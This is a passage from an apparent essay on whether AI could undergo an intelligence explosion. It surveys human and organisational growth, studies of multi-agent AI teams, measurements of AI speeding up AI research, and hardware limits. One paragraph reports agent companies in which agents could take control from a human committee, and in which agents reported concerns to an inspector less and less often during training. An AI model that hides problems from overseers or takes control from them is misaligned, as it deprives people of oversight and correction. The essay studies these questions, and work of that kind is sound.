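If Kremer is roughly right, societies of ordinary brains once had a growth exponent above 1. That would contradict the strongest uniqueness claim, that only computers could ever support an intelligence explosion. The evidence is indirect, because the number of people technology could feed is only a rough measure of how well societies solved problems. Growth may also have been only exponential between jumps, as in Hanson's account.

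Societies might accelerate again without AI if more of their people became researchers. Only about one person in a thousand works in research today, so the number of researchers could double about ten times before it included everyone. After that, its growth would depend on births again.

The dates in these studies don't carry over to computers. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from a curve fitted to thousands of years in which new workers took decades to raise. A loop that can add workers in a day might have the same growth exponent but run hundreds of times as fast, or have a different exponent.

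We also can't learn from history about delays that were too short to matter at the time. A farmer who tests a new kind of wheat has to wait a year for the harvest. That wait hardly slowed a loop in which the next generation of farmers took 25 years to grow up. If AI systems could double their numbers every month, their workforce could double 12 times while they waited for the same harvest.

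## Organisations, teams and groups of AI agents

No firm, state or university has undergone an intelligence explosion, although firms appear to have a feedback loop with a short generation time. A firm can reorganise itself within months, and if it then earns more, it can hire more people. It does not have to wait for children to grow up, as a whole society does, because it can hire adults whom others have raised and trained.

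Hiring mostly moves skilled people from one organisation to another. When a drug company recruits 500 chemists, its rivals and the universities have 500 fewer. For a while, one firm can add chemists at a much faster rate than the profession grows, but all firms together can't. Organisations also become harder to run as they grow.

### Why large organisations slow down

If everyone in a group of *n* people deals directly with everyone else, the group has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 4,950 for 100 people and about 50 million for 10,000. Suppose each link takes one minute of both people's time each day. Each person would spend 99 minutes a day keeping up with colleagues in the group of 100, but would need 9,999 minutes, or nearly a week, to do the same in the group of 10,000.

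The software engineer Fred Brooks used this arithmetic in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) apply the idea to AI agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. They point out that the formula is an upper bound, because most members never need to talk to most others.

Having managers makes most of the links between workers unnecessary. If each manager supervises ten people, 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers and only 11,110 links. But a message between distant departments may pass through seven managers, and if each of the eight hand-offs preserves 90% of the important information, 43% arrives.

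Members also have their own goals. The American bank Wells Fargo set its branch staff demanding sales targets, and estimated in 2017 that staff might have opened up to 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. Audits can catch this, but auditors cost money and have their own goals too. In a state, the officials who must carry out a reform may be those who lose most from it. It may also take years to tell whether the reform worked.

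Scientific institutions have the further problem that newcomers must learn more and more before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, of the growth equation) calls this the burden of knowledge. He found that Nobel laureates and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. Scientists can shorten their training by specialising, but then more of them are needed to cover the same range of knowledge, and the number of links between them grows again.

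Finally, a successful organisation is hard to copy. The economist Chad Syverson reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, plants near the top of the productivity range make almost twice as much from the same inputs as plants near the bottom. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile firms free advice on standard methods, such as recording defects and keeping track of stock. Productivity rose by 17% in a year. When the researchers returned nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices. The methods were not secret, but they depended on habits and on managers who might leave.

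### Team size and group intelligence

Scientists work in larger teams than they used to. Stefan Wuchty and colleagues (2007) found that the average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, and found that small teams more often took a field in a new direction, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Team size may not cause this difference, since people may assemble a large team only once they know what to build.

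Some groups may also be better than others at almost everything, as some people are. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) tested this on 699 people in groups of two to five, who solved puzzles, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for over 40% of the variation. This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average IQ, and more strongly with how evenly they took turns to speak.

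Later tests disagree about whether the factor exists and what explains it. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that the members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, with no significant benefit from taking turns. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and doubted that there was a general factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies of more than 1,300 groups and found a general factor. How a group worked together predicted this factor better than the members' individual skill did.

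If Woolley is right, a group could become more capable by reorganising itself, without any member becoming cleverer. But the gains from fairer turn-taking stop once everyone gets a fair turn to speak. Studies of small groups that meet for a few hours also can't show whether a large institution could keep finding new improvements like this for decades.

### Are companies already superintelligent?

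In 1998, Bostrom denied that companies are superintelligences because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with one, an objection about what counts as an intellect. In *Superintelligence*, he allowed for a "collective superintelligence" made of many smaller intellects, but required it to vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many general domains. Existing companies fail that test by definition because they are among the current systems.

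The opposing view is based on what organisations can do that no individual could, such as designing and building an airliner. Evans and colleagues add that corporations and states act in ways that no member fully controls. Genewein and colleagues, who require a superintelligence to surpass large human organisations, list groups of AI agents as one of four routes to it.

Both sides can accept that an aircraft manufacturer can do far more than any of its engineers, yet may take a month to answer a question that one of them could answer in a minute. An intelligence explosion would also require a company to get better at designing organisations as it grew, and a long record of building better aircraft is not evidence that it can do this.

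### A society of people and machines

Evans and colleagues argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new social units. They cite evidence that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Law and bureaucracy later allowed institutions to coordinate over longer periods than any participant could. Evans and colleagues think large language models continue this sequence because the models learn from the record of human communication.

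The next jump would come from 8 billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent could copy itself, give each copy part of a hard problem and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same, and the group could dissolve once it had an answer. Evans and colleagues compare the growth of such a society to that of a city. They want it to have institutions like a courtroom, which works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them.

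Much of this is an interpretation of history, and the term "social unit" is loose enough to cover both a troop of monkeys and a tax office. But one part of the argument, the claim that AI models already reason by debating with themselves, rests on experiments.

### Debate inside one model

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to ordinary chat models and to two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They used another AI system to search the text for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreements. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than a chat model from the same family to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change viewpoint, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

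To test whether this helps, they altered a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 while it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the goal is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when the researchers amplified an internal signal that normally accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and fell to 23.8% when they suppressed it.

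They also trained a small model on such puzzles, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Self-questioning and disagreement became more common anyway. Models that had first studied examples of dialogue learned faster than models that had first studied correct monologues about the same problems. After 40 training steps, the dialogue group was about 38% accurate and the monologue group about 28%.

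The altered model is the best evidence, because it shows that the signal affects accuracy. But amplifying the signal also made the model check its answers and abandon bad approaches more often. A person working alone does these things too, so they aren't necessarily signs of a group discussion. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the text records a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. They ran the training experiments only on small models and fairly simple tasks.

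Debate between separate copies of a model doesn't always help, even if debate inside one model does. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of one small model got 60.7% of answers right when they debated and 66.7% when each revised its own work alone. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that much of the improvement people credit to debate comes from combining the answers, as in a vote. Copies may learn little from one another when they have the same blind spots.

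### What happens when developers add agents

A team of agents usually uses more computing power than one agent, so a team's higher score may come from the extra computing rather than from teamwork. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared teams and single agents with the same total computing budget. Across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average, but the effect varied enormously. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. Teams whose agents worked separately did 70% worse than a single agent at planning tasks in the game Minecraft. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. One team assigned one agent to research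 the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory.

Teams also tended to do worse than one agent when that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The number of reasoning steps grew faster than the number of agents, so with a fixed budget, each agent had fewer tokens for reasoning as the team grew. The budgets were small, however, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt.

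Teams of agents also perform worse when information is split among them. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for a problem among up to 100 agents, who had to exchange messages until all of them had the right answer. On the harder problems, the success rate of 50-agent teams was 80% to 100% lower than that of a single agent with all the data. The agents often collected enough information but failed to combine it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 agents to 20 usually increased the total work done, but the efficiency of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2%.

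More recent systems have coordinated far larger groups. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recreate large programs from scratch in six hours. The agents had no manager. Each one announced which part it would work on, tested its code, merged it into the shared version and chose another part. On five very hard programs, the average share of tests passed was 19% with one agent, 21% with eight, 27% with 32 and 29% with 128. On one of the five, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024.

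The last step used eight times as many agents to gain four percentage points. Every group had the same time limit but not the same computing power, so the result shows that a thousand agents can work together productively, but not whether they do so efficiently.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, separated the two effects. They trained a model to run a small company, in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists, all of them copies of the same model. On a test of olympiad-style proofs, the results were:

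| Who did the work | Score | Estimated minutes per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, working normally | 23.8% | – |
| One agent, made to write as much as the company | 38.8% | 132 |
| Company with up to eight specialists | 39.0% | 48 |

Almost all of the gain on this test came from doing more thinking, and the company's main advantage was that it finished in about a third of the time. Smaller companies scored even higher, with those limited to four specialists reaching 45.2%. Across the tests where the company beat an agent working normally, a single agent that produced as much output as the company achieved about four-fifths of the company's gain.

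Dividing agents into several teams may work better than putting them all in one. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that 100 agents did best when split into medium-sized teams that worked in parallel, rather than working separately or as one big team.

The largest groups have worked on mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that shared a database and reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once in the group that made the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Formal proofs suit large groups especially well because a computer can check each piece, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it.

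None of this shows what a million agents could do. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that such swarms will make AI dramatically more capable. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presents a model in which collaborating agents take off once their population passes a threshold. But the benchmark results it uses for comparison come from groups of one, four and sixteen agents, which the paper acknowledges "do not establish a scaling law".

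### Do agents escape the costs of coordination?

AI agents reduce some of the burden of coordination but don't eliminate it. In Zarov and colleagues' companies, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight, a much slower increase than if everyone had talked to everyone else. As training went on, the chief executives increasingly hired lead engineers, and the other specialists followed the lead's work instead of one another's. Brooks had recommended a similar arrangement for human programmers, in which one person writes the central code and the others support that person.

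Unlike Brooks's programmers, each agent had the advantage of being able to read a complete record of what any other agent had thought and done, but reading also takes time. Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 and found that the amount of text per agent was lowest with around eight. They did not measure whether the work was better with that number.

Identical weights don't guarantee that agents will cooperate, either. Zarov and colleagues tested their model on a game in which eight agents each choose between a modest guaranteed reward and a larger one that requires at least six of them to cooperate. The share who cooperated fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end, mostly because agents worried that the others wouldn't. In another test, agents discovered that they could take control from a human committee, but none did so at any stage of training. Early in training,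 agents reported concerns to an independent inspector in every run. Later, they contacted the inspector or the committee in at most 7% of runs. Like the bank's head office, the people in charge of such a company might not hear about a problem inside it.

The burden of knowledge is much smaller for agents, because a new agent is already trained and only has to catch up on the project. Good practices also spread more easily among agents. In the pandoc experiment, two agents agreed on a procedure for checking and merging code, others adopted it, and they revised it after some failures. Developers could give that procedure to every future team as a page of instructions.

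A team of AI agents can also be made to forget. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that agents' progress flattened as their working sessions grew longer, even when they could communicate. On one programming task, a team whose agents periodically cleared their sessions finished 15% ahead of agents working separately. A firm can't clear its employees' memories when they stop making progress, so it has to bring in new people instead.

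How well agents share work could decide whether automated research accelerates. Zarov and colleagues found that the amount of code a company wrote grew as *N*^0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification and as *N*^0.66 on open-ended ones, where *N* is the number of specialists. If research output depended on the number of AI researchers in the same way, λ in Jones's equation would be 0.31 or 0.66. With β at 0.4 and a fixed set of chips, the growth exponent would then be 0.91 or 1.26, on either side of the threshold of 1. These figures are only illustrative, because lines of code are a poor measure of research and the companies were tiny, but they suggest that better organisation could matter as much as better models.

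### Social in form, electronic underneath

Evans and colleagues may well be right that the next jump in intelligence will come from a society instead of a single machine, but that would not count in favour of human societies as a substrate. A thousand people could follow the same rules as the agents that rebuilt pandoc, and the system borrows its tools from human programmers. But someone would have to find those people, pay them and persuade them to start at the same time. If the rules worked badly, the same people couldn't repeat the project the next day with no memory of the first attempt.

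That makes organisations of agents much easier to improve than organisations of people. Bloom and colleagues' experiment in India covered 28 plants, and it took nine years to learn which practices would last. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared 260 arrangements of agents in a single study. Zarov and colleagues trained whole companies of agents by reinforcing whatever had worked, which improved every part of them, including hiring and peer review. In Chalmers's terms, building a better organisation is a far more extendible method when its members are programs.

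The mixed society that Evans and colleagues predict would still have some of the old delays, because it would include people. By Amdahl's law, adding agents to a project could never make it take less time than its human committee needs to make decisions. The committee could hand over more decisions, but Evans and colleagues want people to keep a role in these institutions, so that no single intelligence, human or artificial, regulates itself.

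## Measurements of AI improving AI

AI companies now use their models for part of the research that produces the next models. Computing is therefore the only substrate in which people can measure the feedback loop while it is running, instead of inferring it from old population figures. Companies and outside evaluators have measured how much research AI can do and whether progress has sped up. Self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to keep speeding up even if a company's chips and staff stay the same. It is harder to tell whether that would happen, and economists still rely on a model and some very rough numbers to estimate it.

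### How much of the work AI can do

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues calculated it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by timing skilled people on the same tasks. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

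Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months. The trend has become steeper, but a constant doubling time means steady exponential growth, so the new figure doesn't show that the growth rate will keep rising. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster trend to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will slow once this training uses a sizeable share of developers' computing power. In that case, much of the change would be a one-time gain from a new training method rather than a sign that AI had begun to improve itself.

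Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models do much worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

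OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, studies the tasks that its researchers give to AI agents. It estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users.

By this measure, agents complete about half of the tasks that take two to four hours. METR's tests give estimates as high as 27 hours for the task length at which the best public models succeed half the time. Real research tasks are often vaguer than test questions, and agents may lack context that a colleague would have. The OpenAI figure also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. It could rise because researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, or understate the agents'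 progress because researchers now delegate harder tasks.

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), found that by mid-August agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

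### Has progress become faster?

More work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Three figures for Anthropic, the first two of which Cunningham and colleagues collected, show how much the apparent speed-up depends on what one measures:

| Measure | Reported increase |
|---|---|
| Code that each engineer adds per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times |
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain, April 2026 | about 4 times |
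| Pace at which models improve on tests, since October 2025 | about 2 times |

The periods differ, but we would expect a pattern like this. Some of the extra code is probably not very useful, and faster programming doesn't shorten a training run. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey because its sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

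The last figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most direct study so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

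Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tailor their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that an earlier estimate without the latest unreleased models was about 1.7.

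METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

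By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

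An executive's remark is weaker evidence than an index that a company has tracked over time, but the two don't have to conflict. If ideas get harder to find, a research team needs more and more effort to keep up a steady pace, and AI may be supplying some of that effort. AI might then have kept Google DeepMind's progress from slowing, even though it didn't speed it up.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as a thermometer does. If Anthropic's recent points were easier to gain than earlier ones, its pace on the index could double without capability improving twice as fast.

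### What money buys and what the loop adds

AI would be improving quickly even if it did no research. Developers have increased training compute by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. On the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, doubling either training compute or efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. If training compute grew 4.5-fold and efficiency threefold each year, models would gain about 17 points a year, nearly 10 of them from the added compute.

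The other 7 points come from research, but much of that progress also comes from greater spending. The leading companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips have each roughly tripled every year. Even several years of very fast progress are therefore weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. The change in pace is better evidence, because training compute was already growing rapidly before October 2025.

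METR's estimates allow a rough division of Anthropic's current progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 80% of the difference, or 0.8. That is two-fifths of the current pace, and chips, staff and other improvements account for the rest. (The old pace probably already included a little help from AI.)

Even the part that comes from AI might not accelerate further. If AI doubles the pace of research once and then stops adding to it, progress is still exponential, with a higher but constant growth rate. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about individual agents: a system can keep producing better agents by a fixed method without getting better at producing them.

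Money isn't fully separate from the loop of AI improving AI, because better models earn revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues count this as a feedback loop too, though a slower one. For now, investors who expect future returns provide most of the money, and less of it comes from current revenue.

### The 15% threshold

To see whether the research loop could accelerate without more hardware, Cunningham and colleagues model three steps. Research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress accelerates if

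returns to research effort × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points from greater efficiency > 1

The returns to research effort are, as before, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues put them at 1, because both efficiency and research inputs have been tripling each year. They estimate that the last term, the number of ECI points a model gains when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, is 6.5. The middle term then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

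If algorithms become twice as efficient, AI gains about 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort almost doubles, which is roughly enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency in the same time. If each point raises it by 9%, effort rises by only 47%, so the next doubling takes longer.

They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain.

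This calculation depends heavily on the fourfold gain, which is the staff's own guess and probably too high. If the true gain was only twofold, the figure is 4.4%. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and estimating its effect on their own work, which is only one input to research.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points made staff 30% more productive and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, then the later points each added about 15%, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

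The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve go as high as tenfold a year. Research inputs may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The table shows how changing one of these figures affects the threshold. The fivefold growth in the last row is an invented figure.

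| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research inputs | Returns to research effort | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.7 | 23% |

With the faster estimate of algorithmic progress, 9% per ECI point would already be enough to cross the threshold. We therefore can't tell from the model with any confidence which side of the threshold AI research is on. Lewis's objection matters less here because the choice of scale cancels out. If ECI points were half as large, each would add less research effort, but each doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points.

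Companies could replace some of these guesses with data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. They also suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams extra labour or computing power, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

### Returns to research in software

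Earlier studies estimated the returns from the history of particular kinds of software. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil and colleagues found returns of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, just below the level at which a feedback loop would accelerate. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more optimistic about AI software, concluding that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In a related model that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

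Erdil and colleagues and Eth and Davidson both find that software progress slows if the number of human researchers stays the same. They differ on whether AI researchers, whose numbers grow as software improves, would be enough to reverse the slowdown. That depends on whether the returns are slightly above or slightly below 1, and the data aren't precise enough to tell which. The evidence from Stockfish, a single narrow program, also may not apply to language models, which improve through better data, training methods and use of chips. Some of these may have much more room for improvement than others.

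The returns in software alone may not determine whether growth accelerates, either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several technologies that improve one another. Suppose software and chips each have a growth exponent of 0.6 when nothing else improves, so progress in either would slow down on its own. If each also speeds up progress in the other, with an exponent of 0.5, the combined exponent is 1.1 when they advance together, and growth accelerates. However, this loop would no longer run on fixed hardware.

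### Do experiments need scarce computing power?

AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments on the same kinds of chip that run AI agents. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If an AI company had a million automated researchers but no additional chips for experiments, most of them might be left waiting for results.

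How serious this is depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. With a fixed supply of chips, better researchers might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) looked at how a few AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as the relative prices changed. Labour and computing power could easily replace each other in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in another that used the same companies' data and assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

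Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses the Anthropic study to test whether computing power is already a strict bottleneck on AI progress. If it were, more AI labour would have made little difference, but progress roughly doubled in speed while computing power grew no faster than before. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, which some economists hold, but not a bottleneck that appears somewhat later. He regards METR's results as a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion and a much stronger reason to expect full automation of AI research soon.

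Events at OpenAI suggest that computing power is still in great demand. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used to train models of that class fell by 59% within a week. Training of other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. OpenAI also expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

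A further worry is that some algorithms may help only in very large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress in pretraining was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If developers stopped enlarging their models, new algorithms might bring much smaller gains than they have so far. But developers have expected to keep building larger models, so they have had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large ones. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for and find different algorithms.

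### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad asks for much stronger evidence than a doubling in speed. He disputes the claim that growth will stay exponential or faster until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, and he considers this so unlikely in advance that only excellent evidence should persuade us. The Anthropic study covers one company and about a year of faster progress. It shows that AI can speed up AI research, which is a necessary step, but provides little evidence about what would happen after many rounds of AI improving AI.

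Thorstad's best-supported objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. As the semiconductor figures showed, falling research productivity alone doesn't rule out acceleration. METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop further acceleration over the next year. But he expects even a mild decline to add up over many cycles, and one year of data can't rule that out.

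The second objection is that bottlenecks will limit the overall speed, as in Amdahl's law. The figures from Anthropic are consistent with this. If AI makes two-thirds of the research process four times as fast and does not speed up the rest, the overall pace doubles. Making those two-thirds instantaneous would triple the original pace, and any further gain would require speeding up the remaining third.

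That third could consist of experiments, training runs or human decisions, and AI may eventually speed up some of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider temporary "growth spurts" likely. For example, software that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. In their model, progress can also accelerate on tasks with checkable answers while other abilities lag, as METR's tests of judgement suggest they do now. So Thorstad is probably right that bottlenecks will slow the process at times, but the evidence shows that they have not stopped it so far.

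Thorstad's third objection is that growth runs into physical limits. Smaller transistors are harder to make and to keep cool, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are limits on hardware, but software can improve even when hardware doesn't. Because of better algorithms, matching the language model GPT-2 on a standard measure of training took about 1/700 as much computing power in 2026 as in 2019. This weakens the objection when AI improves AI through software, although software must also have limits, and nobody knows how close they are.

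Finally, Thorstad argues that enormous gains in hardware produce only modest gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold in 50 years, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess ratings, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

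Each doubling of training compute also adds a roughly constant number of points to the ECI. Linear gains on a test can still drive an explosion if each point multiplies research productivity by a large enough factor. On Cunningham and colleagues' main figures, a 15% productivity gain per point would be enough, but 9% is not.

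## What computing depends on: factories, experiments and human knowledge

Programmers can change an AI system in an afternoon, but the system runs on chips that take years to design and make. If every round of improvement needed new chips, computers would lose much of their advantage in cycle time. The sufficiency claim, that computing could have an intelligence explosion by itself, therefore depends on how much AI can improve using the hardware and knowledge people have already given it.

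### From a design to a data centre

Suppose an AI system thinks of a better AI chip. Someone has to turn the idea into a layout of billions of transistors and check it in simulation. A factory then builds the layout on silicon wafers in more than a thousand steps. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, using parts from thousands of suppliers. Another plant packages the chips with memory, and builders install them in a data centre with enough power to run them.

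The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and building permits. The table adds rough figures for the other stages:

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Design a new AI chip | 2 to 3 years |
| Make and package chips in an existing factory | 4 to 6 months |
| Build and install a lithography machine | 1 to 2 years |
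| Build a chip factory | 3 to 4 years |
| Build a large data centre | under 2 years |
| Connect a new power plant to the American grid | about 5 years |

Companies work on many of these stages at once, so the total time isn't simply the sum of the stages. If the factory and data centre already exist, a 37-month cycle might consist of 30 months of design, five of manufacturing and two of installation. AI that made design ten times as fast would cut the cycle to ten months. Even if design were instant, manufacturing and installation would take seven months, close to the six-month cycle for a new AI model. A design that needed a new factory would take several years.

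### How fast computing capacity is growing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, so growth has slowed but is still very fast. Some signs suggest further slowing, though these could be due to chance or to a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

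Capacity can double in nine months, even though a factory takes years to build, partly because chipmakers started building factories long ago and new chips do more with the same silicon. AI companies have also bought manufacturing capacity that would otherwise have gone to other products, which they can't do indefinitely. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the calculating. They could use about eight times as much logic capacity before none was left for phones and laptops, but more memory and packaging would have to come mostly from suppliers expanding. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, has most of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic and nearly all of it for this kind of packaging.

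Electricity will also run short if growth continues for long. AI already uses tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, and the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If AI's total use started at 35 gigawatts and doubled at the same rate, it would exceed the world's current electricity use in about five and a half years.

AI infrastructure is also expensive, with spending close to $1 trillion a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that five of the largest technology companies would soon be investing more cash than their businesses brought in. After that, they would need savings, loans or outside investors to keep expanding.

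### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops according to what AI has to improve:

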